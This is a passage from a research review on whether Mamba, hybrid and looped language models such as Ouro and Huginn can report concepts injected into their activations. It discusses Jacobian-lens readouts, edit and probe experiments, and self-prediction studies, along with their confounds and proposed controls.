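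These probes read the stream, but the recurrent state can be harder to decode. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes trained on the raw final state of Mamba-130M learned nothing and always predicted the most common label. Another way of reading recurrent states has since found a good deal of information in larger models, so such a failure doesn't necessarily mean the state is empty.

### What the stream and the state each hold

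Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the Jacobian lens, which finds the directions that lead a network toward particular words, from the stream to the recurrent state. They used these models:

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | State-space | 2.8 billion | 64 |
| Mamba-2 | State-space | 2.7 billion | 64 |
| Mamba-3, in two variants | State-space | 1.5 billion each | 24 |
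| Pythia | Transformer | 2.8 billion | 32 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Hybrid | 30 billion, about 3 billion active per token | 52 |

Nemotron is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its feed-forward networks. Nvidia says this version has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its 52 layers are probably split the same way as in its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and six attention layers, according to Nvidia.

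For each recurrent layer, Wang and Reid computed

$$J^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state after token $t$ and $Z$ is the sum of the final residual stream over that token and all later ones. They averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The lens involves no training on labeled concepts, so it can't learn an answer that the network itself does not use.

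They made two versions. The readout-only lens counts just the path through the layer's output at the current token. The full-path lens also counts what the state does by surviving into later tokens. If $r_t$ is the effect through the current output, the full effect $g_t$ follows from working backward through the text:

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

If every $r_t$ is 1 and the text is long, a number in the state that keeps 90% of its value at each token has a full effect of 10, while one that keeps 50% has a full effect of 2. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to the parts of the state that last longer.

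Wang and Reid compared stream and state using prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. They checked how high each lens ranked that concept among the words in the vocabulary. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how readable the concept is, whether or not the model answers correctly. The table gives the results for Mamba-2. The last column shows the scores when they shuffled the numbers in the state before reading it.

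| Task | Stream | State | Both | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state was more readable than the stream on all six tasks in Mamba-2, five in Mamba-1, and four or five in the two variants of Mamba-3. A simple sum of the two readings beat the stream alone on at least five tasks in every Mamba model.

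One prompt asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. At layer 28, Mamba-2's state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The state seemed to keep the concept available for later use in the stream on this prompt, but not on another. When Mamba-2 worked out the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared late in the stream and never reached the state's top 100, yet the model answered correctly.

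Wang and Reid also used 80-word lists, counting how many earlier words appeared among a lens's top five predictions in at least one layer. Toward the end of the lists, the state lens recovered on average 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. The stream lens recovered 2.1 in Pythia, but nobody read Pythia's key-value cache, so the lower count does not show that it retained less. The count also depends on how many layers the researchers examine. For Mamba-1, it was only 0.3 when they used a small subset of layers.

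Content that can be read from a model's state may also have no effect on its answer. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent concept directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, in all 33 of its middle layers, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. They also tested whether a concept in the state can affect what the model says, which matters more for introspection.

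They asked each model to name a member of a category, such as a country, and edited its activations to replace the likely answer, "Canada", with "Brazil". They call this verbal report, although the model is answering a question about countries and not about itself. One method measures how far the state $x$ points along the Canada direction $a$, then shifts it by that amount toward the Brazil direction $b$:

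$$x' = x + (x^\top a)(b - a)$$

If $x^\top a$ is negative, the shift goes the wrong way, so Wang and Reid used its absolute value, $|x^\top a|$, instead. With this correction, edits to Mamba-2's state alone put the new word among the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, up from none. From the first method alone, one might have concluded that nothing in Mamba-2's state could affect its output.

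The size of an edit also mattered. Holding the corrected edits to a small fixed size reduced successes in Mamba-2 from 258 to 49. Edits that are too large can also fail. In a task where the model had to use the new concept, such as naming a country's capital, doubling the strength of the original method in Mamba-1 reduced successes from 12 of 192 trials to none.

Making a model say a word is also easier than making it use the concept. When Wang and Reid replaced Einstein with Newton and asked for the scientist's first name, models tended to answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac". On 90 such two-step questions, editing Mamba-3's state alone produced the requested answer 16 times, and editing the state and stream together never did. A correct name in an injection test may likewise show only that the vector pushed that word into the output.

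### Naming an injected word

In the introspection test, Wang and Reid told the model that a researcher might inject a word into its activations. They then injected one and asked the model whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. They also wrote the start of the model's reply, which began "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and stopped where the word should come. A trial counted as a success only if the injected word was the model's most probable next token.

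They built the vectors for the recurrent state with the readout-only lens and injected them persistently while the model read the question. The injection strength was eight times the average size of the activations in each edited layer. If a state carries each injection forward, the total can grow well beyond eight times that average.

| Model | Word injected into the stream | Word injected into the state |
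|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2 of 99 | No recurrent state |
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |

The models succeeded on words that were unlikely without an injection. In one trial, "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron without the injection, and first in both with it.

The test measures only identification, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection. The model had no chance to say "no", so its score doesn't show whether it could tell an injected trial from an untouched one. The models might well have failed a detection test, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no useful detection in base transformers, and Nemotron and the Mamba models here also had no post-training.

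Even as a test of identification, the experiment leaves open a simpler explanation. The lens finds directions that make a word more likely, and the supplied opening stops where a word is needed, so the injection could make the model write "lightning" there just as it would in any other sentence. Lederman and Mahowald's results in large transformers point to the same direct effect. A useful control would inject the same vectors before an unrelated sentence that stops just before a quoted word. If "lightning" came first there too, the score of 93 out of 99 would show how strongly Nemotron's state drives its output but would not be evidence of introspection.

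Another result suggests that these models have little control over their states. Wang and Reid told the models to focus on a concept or to suppress it, then checked whether the lens could read it. In Mamba-2's state, the lens could read the concept in 15 percent of cases when the model was told to focus on it, 17 percent when it was told to suppress it and 20 percent in the control condition. Small base models often follow instructions poorly, so this may reflect their general skill more than their access to their own states.

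### Why the gap is not evidence about attention

Nemotron succeeded 93 times and Mamba-3 49 times, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Nemotron's attention layers may explain its lead, but the models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary, and Nemotron has expert layers that Mamba-3 lacks. Wang and Reid say that their comparison does not isolate architecture.

The rest of the table also fits poorly with an explanation based on attention. Pythia uses attention in every layer but named only two words. Nemotron named none when the word was in its stream, even though its attention layers could read it there directly. The pure state-space models, which have no attention, scored from 0 to 49. Nemotron's recurrent layers are Mamba-2 layers, yet Mamba-2 itself named only four words.

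The injections also differed between models. Wang and Reid edited 33 recurrent layers in Mamba-2, 13 in Mamba-3 and 12 in Nemotron. In Mamba-1, they edited only a sample of 12 layers, which may partly explain its zero. An injection of "eight times the average" does not have the same effect in each network, or in the stream and state of a single network. Differences in training cannot explain the contrast between 6 and 49 within Mamba-3, but a difference in the effective strength of the injections could.

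Wang and Reid also compare these scores with that of Qwen3.6-27B, which named none of 101 injected words in their earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). The best of those words ranked only 173rd. They treat Qwen as a standard transformer, but the previous release, Qwen3.5, was already a hybrid. If Qwen3.6 has the same design, its zero comes from injecting words into the residual stream of another hybrid, with nothing injected into its recurrent states.

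Repeating the test on matched pairs such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would give better evidence. No comparable test appears to exist for RWKV, Falcon Mamba or xLSTM, a newer relative of the LSTM. Paulo and colleagues steered RWKV and examined the text it wrote, but did not ask it whether it noticed anything. Falcon Mamba would be a useful addition because it is more than twice as large as any pure Mamba model in the table.

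### Prompts written for transformers

The usual prompts need rewriting for these models. Three of the four wordings that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried begin with a researcher who studies "transformer-based language models like you", which is false of Mamba and only partly true of a hybrid. The model's own description of its architecture doesn't help because, as Lindsey notes, it may come from training alone.

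Their explanatory preamble, which helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B so much, causes a bigger problem. According to the preamble, information travels up through the layers and across tokens through the key-value cache, which makes earlier activations directly available to later processing. A pure recurrent model has no key-value cache and retains earlier activations only as part of a compressed state.

Not all of the preamble is wrong for Mamba. It notes that information can move up a layer or across a token in any order, which gives

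$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

paths between one point in the network and another that is $m$ layers higher and $n$ tokens later. For two layers and three tokens, that makes ten paths. The count suits a recurrent model at least as well as a transformer, because a recurrent state really does move one token at a time, while attention can jump. A corrected preamble could keep this passage and replace the claim about the cache with one about a fixed-size memory.

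A false description does not necessarily lower accuracy. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also told models that someone had fine-tuned their weights, when the researchers had instead altered the activations. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well with this false description as with the true one. Qwen2.5-72B reached its highest accuracy, 96.6 percent, when given the false description and a poetic text about attention. In Llama 3.3 70B, the accurate preamble raised the false positive rate to 97 percent.

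Since prompts have such different effects on different transformers, a comparison of architectures should not rest on a prompt that accurately describes only one of them. The main test could use a prompt that refers to "language models like you" and asks whether some concept seems especially prominent, without mentioning a mechanism. A second test could give every model both explanations, one about a cache and one about a recurrent state. If the false explanation helped Mamba as much as the true one, the improvement would not be due to the explanation's content.

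Small models also need a different question. The Mamba models in Wang and Reid's test are small enough that the drift toward "yes" reported in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* could account for any apparent detection. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' identification test, the model instead picks the injected concept from a numbered list. They reshuffle the list between trials, so a vector that promotes the word "lightning" does not directly promote the right digit. State-space models may struggle with this format, as they did with lettered answers, so the researcher should first run the control question about a word that appears openly in the text.

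She should also account for answers that a model picks often whatever concept is injected. With the accurate wording and the preamble, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picked "programming" in 99.7 percent of trials in which that concept was injected, but also in 43 percent of trials overall. It picked "love" in only 38.9 percent of the trials with that concept, against 4.8 percent overall. The ratio of the two rates is 2.3 for "programming" and 8.1 for "love", so an answer of "love" was stronger evidence that the concept had been injected.

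### Asking about an earlier turn when only the state survives

In Wang and Reid's test, the injection lasted while the model read the question. The earlier-turn test, in which the vector is gone before the question begins, would show what a recurrent model can report from memory. It could run as follows:

1. The researcher writes the first exchange of a conversation in advance and feeds it to the model while adding the concept vector to the stream in the middle layers.
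2. At the end of that exchange, she removes the vector and saves the recurrent state of every layer. She does the same for a clean run without the vector.
3. She continues from each saved state with the same question and compares the probabilities of the possible answers.
4. She repeats the third step with neutral text of various lengths before the question.

Besides its recurrent state, a Mamba layer has a small memory for its convolution, which combines the last few tokens. The experimenter has to save both, but the injected tokens soon drop out of the convolution's memory. After that, only the recurrent states hold any trace of the injection.

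A researcher can estimate how much of the injected concept's trace should remain by multiplying the recorded gate values. In heads that decay quickly, a long question could erase the trace before the model answers. A head that keeps 0.999 of its state per token still has 90 percent after 100 tokens and 37 percent after 1,000. If the model still reports the concept after the trace should have faded from even the slowest-decaying heads, something is wrong with the setup.

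The length of the first exchange also matters. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put their preamble in the first message, so the vector was injected throughout it. A longer preamble gives a transformer more cached tokens that carry the vector, and it lets more of the vector build up in a recurrent model's state. This may partly explain why meaningless filler also helped in some conditions. Researchers should keep the injected stretch the same length in every condition and vary only the text after it.

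Injecting concepts into both the stream and the state would help explain a failure. Suppose Mamba can't report a concept injected into its stream during the first exchange, but can report one injected directly into its state at the end of that exchange. Then the model can read a concept from its state, and the likely fault is that its gates let too little of the concept in from the stream. Yarden and colleagues found the same fault with phone numbers. If Mamba can't report the concept after either injection, but a probe still finds it in the state, the problem lies in using the stored concept.

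A hybrid allows the most direct test of attention's role, because it stores the past in both a cache and recurrent states. After the first exchange, the researcher can combine the cache from the injected run with the recurrent states from the clean run, or the reverse. Both conditions use the same network with the same training, but neither combination arises in normal use, so she would also have to check that the mixture does not disrupt ordinary answers. If the hybrid reports the concept when only the cache carries it, but not when only the recurrent states do, its reports about the past depend on attention.

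## Do looped transformers report their own intermediate states?

In a looped transformer, the early layers receive what the later layers computed in the previous loop, so any mechanism the model has for describing its states can act on them again. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) proposed that the repeated passes might give the model an extra module for monitoring the content of its own representations. If so, a state from an early loop should be at least as easy to report as one from the last loop, because more passes remain in which to inspect it. However, the experiments so far mostly suggest that states from early loops are harder to report.

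### How Ouro and Huginn learn to loop

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ouro and Huginn, which loop in different ways. The Huginn figures below are for 16 loops, the number Wang and Reid used.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Repeated block | All 48 layers | 4 layers, with 2 before and 2 after |
| Loops in training | Always 4 | Varies, 32 on average |
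| Layers applied per token | 192 | 68 |
| Predictions that training corrects | One after every loop | The final one only |
| Encoded input | Enters before the first loop | Enters again at every loop |

Ouro's training corrects a prediction after every loop, so its state at the end of each loop is easy to read as a word. When Wang and Reid applied the output stage after the third loop, the most probable token matched the final one 92 percent of the time. In Huginn, a state from the middle of the process predicted the word the model went on to write at only 15 to 25 percent of positions. Huginn's early loops also get less guidance in training because, as Le and colleagues note, corrections from its final prediction reach back through at most the last eight loops.

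### Injecting a concept into one loop at a time

Chen, Liu and Shao ran Lindsey's test on the 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter versions of Ouro. They took a vector for each of 50 concepts from the layer 80 percent of the way up the stack, then added it to the model's activations in a single loop. They ran the models with one to eight loops, and varied which loop the vector came from and which loop they added it to. Each concept had 64 trials, and a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether Ouro detected an injection and whether it named the right concept.

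Detection tended to improve as the number of loops increased, but Ouro was more likely to detect a vector introduced close to the final loop. Identification improved only when the vector was introduced in the final loop. Chen, Liu and Shao had expected "continuous introspection", with each loop building on the one before, but concluded that Ouro's processing of its own representations seems to be limited to the final loop.

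Even if a model succeeds in the final loop, it may not have inspected its internal state. In Ouro-2.6B, a vector added 80 percent of the way up the last loop passes through about 10 more layers before the output. The same vector added in the first of four loops passes through about 154. The late vector affects the output much more directly, so it could make the model write "volcano" without the model recognizing anything, as Lederman and Mahowald suspect happens in ordinary transformers.

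A simpler explanation for the rise in detection is that extra loops make the model more capable. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B with additional reinforcement learning, on logic puzzles. The model solved 38 percent of them with one loop and 84 percent with two, where a puzzle counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. A model that fails most simple puzzles may also fail to follow a prompt about injected thoughts, and its detection score would then be weak evidence about introspection.

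Ouro was trained to predict with exactly four loops, so runs with five to eight loops fall outside its training conditions. Le and colleagues consider performance at those higher counts separately from the benefit of looping. A trend across one to eight loops therefore combines an increase in skill over the first few loops with unfamiliar operation over the last four.

Chen, Liu and Shao subtracted the rate of false detections, so a model that always reported a detection would score zero. But this doesn't rule out a general push toward "yes".

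### What Ouro states and what a probe can read

The same study tested whether looping helps a model state information that its activations already contain. It compares three kinds of accuracy. $P_{\text{task}}$ is how often the model solves a problem, $P_{\text{stated}}$ is how often it correctly judges whether an answer is right, and $P_{\text{probe}}$ is how often a probe on its activations makes the same judgment correctly. At their best achievable values, these satisfy

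$$P_{\text{task}} \le P_{\text{stated}} \le P_{\text{probe}}$$

A model can judge an answer by solving the problem again and comparing, so its best judgments are at least as accurate as its solutions. A probe could in principle copy the model's own output stage, so the best probe is at least as accurate as the model's best stated judgment. Real models and probes may not follow this order, but a probe that is much more accurate than the model's stated judgments suggests that the network holds information it does not express.

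Chen, Liu and Shao measured the gap on two tasks, training a linear probe on 16,000 examples for each. Ouro had to classify questions and answers as safe or unsafe, and mark solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. As the number of loops grew, Ouro's stated judgments generally became more accurate and the gap narrowed, as the hypothesis predicts.

However, the gap narrowed partly because the probes slowly became less accurate. Suppose stated accuracy rises from 60 to 66 percent while probe accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but 4 points of that reduction come from the information becoming harder for probes to read, not from the model reporting it more accurately.

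Ouro was also judging text from other sources, not itself. Qwen3-235B wrote the mathematics solutions, and the safety examples came from a public dataset. A perfect score would show that Ouro is good at evaluating text written by people or other models, which does not require access to its own states.

Kirin found that information became easier to read over the loops. One probe had to pick the best of several finished answers, with a 28 percent chance of guessing correctly. At layer 8 of Ouro-RLTT, it succeeded 40 percent of the time in the first loop, 56 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. Kirin's result and that of Chen, Liu and Shao may both be right, because Kirin's increase appears in the lower half of the network over four loops, while Chen, Liu and Shao read a layer near the top over eight. The tasks also differed.

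Kirin also tested probes trained on one loop on another. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth loop performed within 2 percentage points of one trained on the first loop when both were tested on the first. Ouro therefore seems to store this information in much the same form in every loop, only more weakly in the first. This removes one possible obstacle to the hypothesis, since a mechanism that could read a state in one loop would not have to handle a different format in another. The state must still carry over between loops, and Wang and Reid's experiments suggest that much of it is lost.

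### Naming a new concept and replacing an old one

Wang and Reid ran two similar-sounding tests that ranked the models differently. In the injection test, they added a concept that the model had no reason to be processing, asked the model to name what it was thinking of, and recorded how high the concept ranked among the possible next tokens. In the swap test, just before the model named something, they replaced the concept behind its answer with another of the same kind, much as they later replaced Canada with Brazil in Mamba models. They built the vectors for both tests with the Jacobian lens.

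| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected concept ranks first | 31% | 0 of 97 | 0 of 101 |
| Swapped-in concept ranks in the top five | 80% | 98% | 69% |
| Swapped-in concept ranks first | 67% | 98% | 49% |

Ouro came closer to naming the injected concepts than 31 percent suggests, because the median concept ranked second. The other two models were nowhere near. One concept, "lightning", was on the list for all three, and its rank at increasing injection strengths shows the difference:

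| Injection strength | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,524 | 15,969 | 10,533 |
| 1 | 622 | 3,935 | 533 |
| 4 | 31 | 3,422 | 218 |
| 8 | 8 | 3,151 | 189 |

At strength 1, the injection moved the word up about as far in Qwen as in Ouro. Stronger injections moved it further up in Ouro but made little difference in Qwen. In Huginn, nearly all the effect came from the weakest injections.

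As with the Mamba models, a high score on the swap test is not a sign of introspection, because the edit redirects an answer the model was already computing. The injection test at least includes a question about the model's own state, but it measures only identification.

Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its training at every loop. They argue that Huginn's training makes existing content easy to redirect into words, but that new content becomes reportable only when each loop's prediction is trained directly. They had expected Huginn to put its content into words well because its states were somewhat readable at every depth. The swap test confirmed this but the injection test did not, so their distinction between existing and new content is partly fitted to the results.

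Their two tests also differ in where the edit takes place. The swap test changed the stream at every token, including the last, where the answer forms. The injection test changed it only at the tokens of the user's instruction, so the concept had to reach the last token through attention. Huginn's 98 percent on the swap test and zero on the injection test could therefore reflect how far the edit had to travel as much as the novelty of the concept. Injecting a new concept at the last token, or swapping an existing one only at earlier tokens, would separate the two explanations.

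The lens may also fit some models better than others. Wang and Reid reconstructed each model's states from up to 50 lens directions at a time, which accounted for 21.5 percent of the variation in Ouro, 10.2 percent in Huginn and 4.3 percent in Qwen. Vectors built from the lens might therefore match Ouro's representations of concepts more closely than they match Qwen's, which would give Ouro an advantage unrelated to self-report.

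Further fine-tuning did not change the injection score. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which was fine-tuned on about 8.3 million additional examples of mathematics, code, science and chat, also ranked the injected concept first in 31 percent of cases. In OLMo 3.1 32B, useful detection appeared only after DPO, and nobody seems to have run the injection test on a looped model trained that way.

The timing of the injection matters most for testing whether Ouro inspects its earlier loops. Wang and Reid kept the concept in Ouro's stream through loops two, three and four, so it was still present when the model produced its answer. The 31 percent result shows that Ouro can name a concept under those conditions, but it could have read the concept from the last loop alone.

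### Why later loops undo an early change

Wang and Reid also tested what happens when an edit to Ouro covers only one loop. They used questions that the model answers by way of an intermediate concept. For instance, if the model is working out the capital of France, replacing the concept of France with Japan should change its answer from Paris to Tokyo. They ran 48 trials in each of four categories and counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept.

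| Loops with the edit | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 of 192 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 of 192 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 of 192 (25%) |

Editing loop three alone succeeded in 29 percent of trials. When an edit in loop two failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of loop four, and the original answer ranked first again. The later loops had recomputed the original answer from the text. When an edit in loop four failed, the original answer already ranked first at the start of the loop, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

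Later loops can undo an early change, but they don't always do so. Editing only loop two worked almost as well for countries as editing all three loops, and nearly all of the loss in effectiveness came from months and animals.

Wang and Reid traced the recovery to the boundary between loops, using a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second it showed "Italy", which stayed readable in the third and fourth. But when they used the lens to carry the representation of Italy from the second loop into the third, almost none of it transferred. It seems that Ouro condenses each loop's results into a state close to a word, because its training rewards this, and the next loop builds its own representation from that state and the text.

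Ouro's later loops can repair a narrow change to an earlier loop's state, but they still depend on what the earlier loops computed. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a single concept in loop two, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, but only 6 did when they removed the ten directions that best described the state there. Removing ten random directions in all the edited loops left 37 correct, so the damage came from losing that particular content.

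Concepts are readable in Huginn from about the second loop to the sixteenth, but the model continually recomputes its content from the text and retains very little from more than about two loops back. This leaves later loops little stored memory to inspect. Wang and Reid tested retention by cutting off the encoded input that Huginn receives at every loop. When they cut it from the eighth loop on, the right answer's median rank, as read through the lens, fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance. When they replaced the input with that of another prompt, even as late as the twelfth loop, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

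These results may explain what Chen, Liu and Shao found. If they added a vector for "volcano" only in the second of four loops, the third and fourth loops would process a text that does not mention volcanoes, and the concept might fade before the answer formed. If they added the vector in the last loop, no later loop could undo it.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the edit experiment, the fourth loop alone was only slightly better than the second loop alone, whereas the last loop stood out in Chen, Liu and Shao's test. One reason might be that by the fourth loop, a question about a country already has a settled answer that the edit must displace, while a question about an injected thought leaves the name of the concept open.

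A direct test would ask Ouro the self-report question and vary only whether the vector is injected in the second loop alone, the fourth alone, or the second through fourth. The researcher would first adjust the injection strength so that each version raised the probability of the concept word equally in ordinary text. If injecting the vector in the second loop alone still made Ouro name or detect the concept more often when asked about its thoughts, then a later loop would have used an earlier state. All comparisons would be within one model, so differences in training could not explain the result. Comparing the looped OLMo-2 model with its control without loops could then show whether looping adds anything to what an ordinary transformer does.

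### The comparison model is a hybrid

The model card for Qwen3.6-27B, reproduced in QXA's *Qwen3.6 27B*, confirms that Wang and Reid's "standard transformer" is a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers. Its 64 layers form 16 groups, each with three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Olmo Hybrid has the same three-to-one pattern. NVIDIA, which distributes a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, also lists its network architecture as hybrid attention, under the broader heading "Transformers".

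The mistake affects how to read Qwen's score of zero in the injection test. Wang and Reid take it as a sign that size cannot substitute for training at every loop, since Qwen has ten times as many parameters as Ouro. But the two models also differ in architecture, because Ouro uses attention in every layer and Qwen in only a quarter of them. In Qwen, a concept injected at the instruction's tokens has to reach the answer through those few attention layers or through the fixed-size states of the recurrent layers, whose gates may block it. Nemotron, a hybrid they tested later, also failed to name words injected into its residual stream, but it named most of those injected into its recurrent states. Wang and Reid did not try injecting into Qwen's recurrent states, so it is unclear whether Qwen would have done the same.

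Qwen is also much larger than Ouro-2.6B, was trained on different data and has gone through post-training, while the main Ouro results come from a base model. The comparison therefore cannot show what looping contributes.

The zero also doesn't represent what transformers of similar size can do. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model with attention in every layer, identified concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had injected into an earlier part of a conversation. With nine possible concepts, perfect answers would carry $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information about which one was injected. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 bits with a prompt that explained how introspection might work.

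The error does not affect the experiments on separate loops within Ouro or the comparison between Ouro and Huginn, because both models are looped transformers with attention throughout. But the two models differ in the size of the repeated block, whether the input is fed back in at every loop, their training data and procedure, and whether training corrects every loop's prediction. Wang and Reid acknowledge that with one pretrained model of each kind they cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training and scale. Testing their explanation for Ouro's success would require two looped models that differ only in which predictions are corrected during training.

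### A sign of coming mistakes in early reasoning

Kirin looked in looped models for information about their own performance that a report could draw on. In the main experiment, Ouro-RLTT worked on logic puzzles that each gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin took the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, kept only the cases in which it had not yet stated an answer, and trained a probe on the activations to predict whether the eventual answer would be right.

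The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 on new questions. Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, reached only 0.515, barely better than guessing. The test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, and Kirin had fixed the test's design before generating the data.

The probe may predict mistakes by recognizing hard questions, without tracking how the model works through them. Kirin tested this with 1,164 new questions that required longer proofs, and gave the baseline token confidence plus six facts about each question, including the length of the proof and which option was correct.

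| Information used to predict correctness | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

When the baseline included facts about the question, it did as well as the probe. Adding the activations raised the score by 0.053, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Most of the probe's large advantage in the first experiment came from comparing it with a baseline that had no information about difficulty.

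But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Kirin also compared 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 52 percent for token confidence and facts about the question. The interval around the probe's result was 64 to 83 percent, and the pairs came from only 43 questions.

The probe may have detected signs that the model was rushing. In 185 of a larger set of 237 pairs, which included the 73, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of those pairs correctly. In the other 52 pairs, it was correct 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Kirin suggests that the model may sometimes rush to a wrong answer, and that this already shows in its early reasoning.

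Those signs are also visible in the text. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens ranked 75 percent of the 73 pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin trained for the purpose, scored 72 percent. So even if Ouro could report what the probe had found, that would not show privileged access, because a reader of the text could make the same prediction.

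The finding is also narrow so far. The probe ranked 53 percent of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems, and 57 percent of the logic pairs correctly on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but both intervals included chance. Looping is probably not essential, because a probe on MiniCPM, an ordinary transformer, could also rank finished answers. It picked the best answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for Ouro-RLTT, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to looping.

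Above all, Kirin never asked the model about its reasoning, and the model may not use the information the probe reads. Lindsey allows that a model could introspect without putting anything into words, but it would still have to represent a fact about its own state. Kirin accepts this standard and uses the term "operational proto-introspection" for information that might at most serve as raw material for introspection.

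Attempts to show that the model uses this information have also failed. Kirin pushed the activations along directions chosen in seven ways, most of them derived from probes, and none consistently changed the model's success rate. These results don't rule out that the model uses the information, because the experiments were small and the directions came from older probes. A direction that predicts success may also be only a side effect of whatever causes the success.

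Ouro's stopping gate is the one component that reads the model's intermediate states and acts on them. Wang and Reid found that, on ordinary text, the gate assigned average probabilities of 3, 14, 34 and 49 percent to stopping after the first, second, third and fourth loops. If the gate could detect when the model needed more loops, it would be a basic form of self-monitoring, although it outputs a number rather than a statement.

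Kirin tested whether the gate could be used to select which logic puzzles should get more loops. For two versions of Ouro, at each of 19 budgets, Kirin compared the gate's allocation with 100 random allocations of the same loops. The gate beat the 95th percentile of the random results in one of 38 comparisons, where about two would be expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues had found that the gate beat a fixed number of loops on the MMLU exam, but there it set the number of loops separately for each token. Deciding when to stop on a token may require only a sign that the prediction has settled, which is much less than is needed to predict whether a whole line of reasoning will succeed.

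To show that Ouro uses the information the probe detects, a researcher would have to change that part of the model's state and find that Ouro's stated chances of being right also changed. She would also have to keep the visible reasoning the same, because otherwise Ouro could base its estimates on that text.

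## Could self-prediction show that one architecture knows itself better?

Injections are hard to match across architectures. Self-prediction avoids this problem because the researcher compares only two pieces of text, a model's forecast of its answer and the answer it gives. But a correct forecast is hard to interpret, since an outside observer could often make the same one.

### Training a rival to predict the model

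Binder and colleagues dealt with this by training a second model on the same evidence about the first. They asked each model for a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model asked to predict its whole answer could just respond to the prompt. They fine-tuned the first model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and the second, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behavior. Both then predicted properties of M1's answers on six datasets not used in training. If only the examples mattered, M1 should have had no consistent lead. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

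| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, although GPT-4o is more capable. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples. The ability depended on the training. Before it, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 percent of the time, slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

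Binder and colleagues then took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. The results varied widely by property. Forecasts of whether an answer took a certain ethical stance matched the new behavior in 76 percent of cases and the old in 24 percent. For the third character of the reply, the figures were 24.9 and 18.3 percent.

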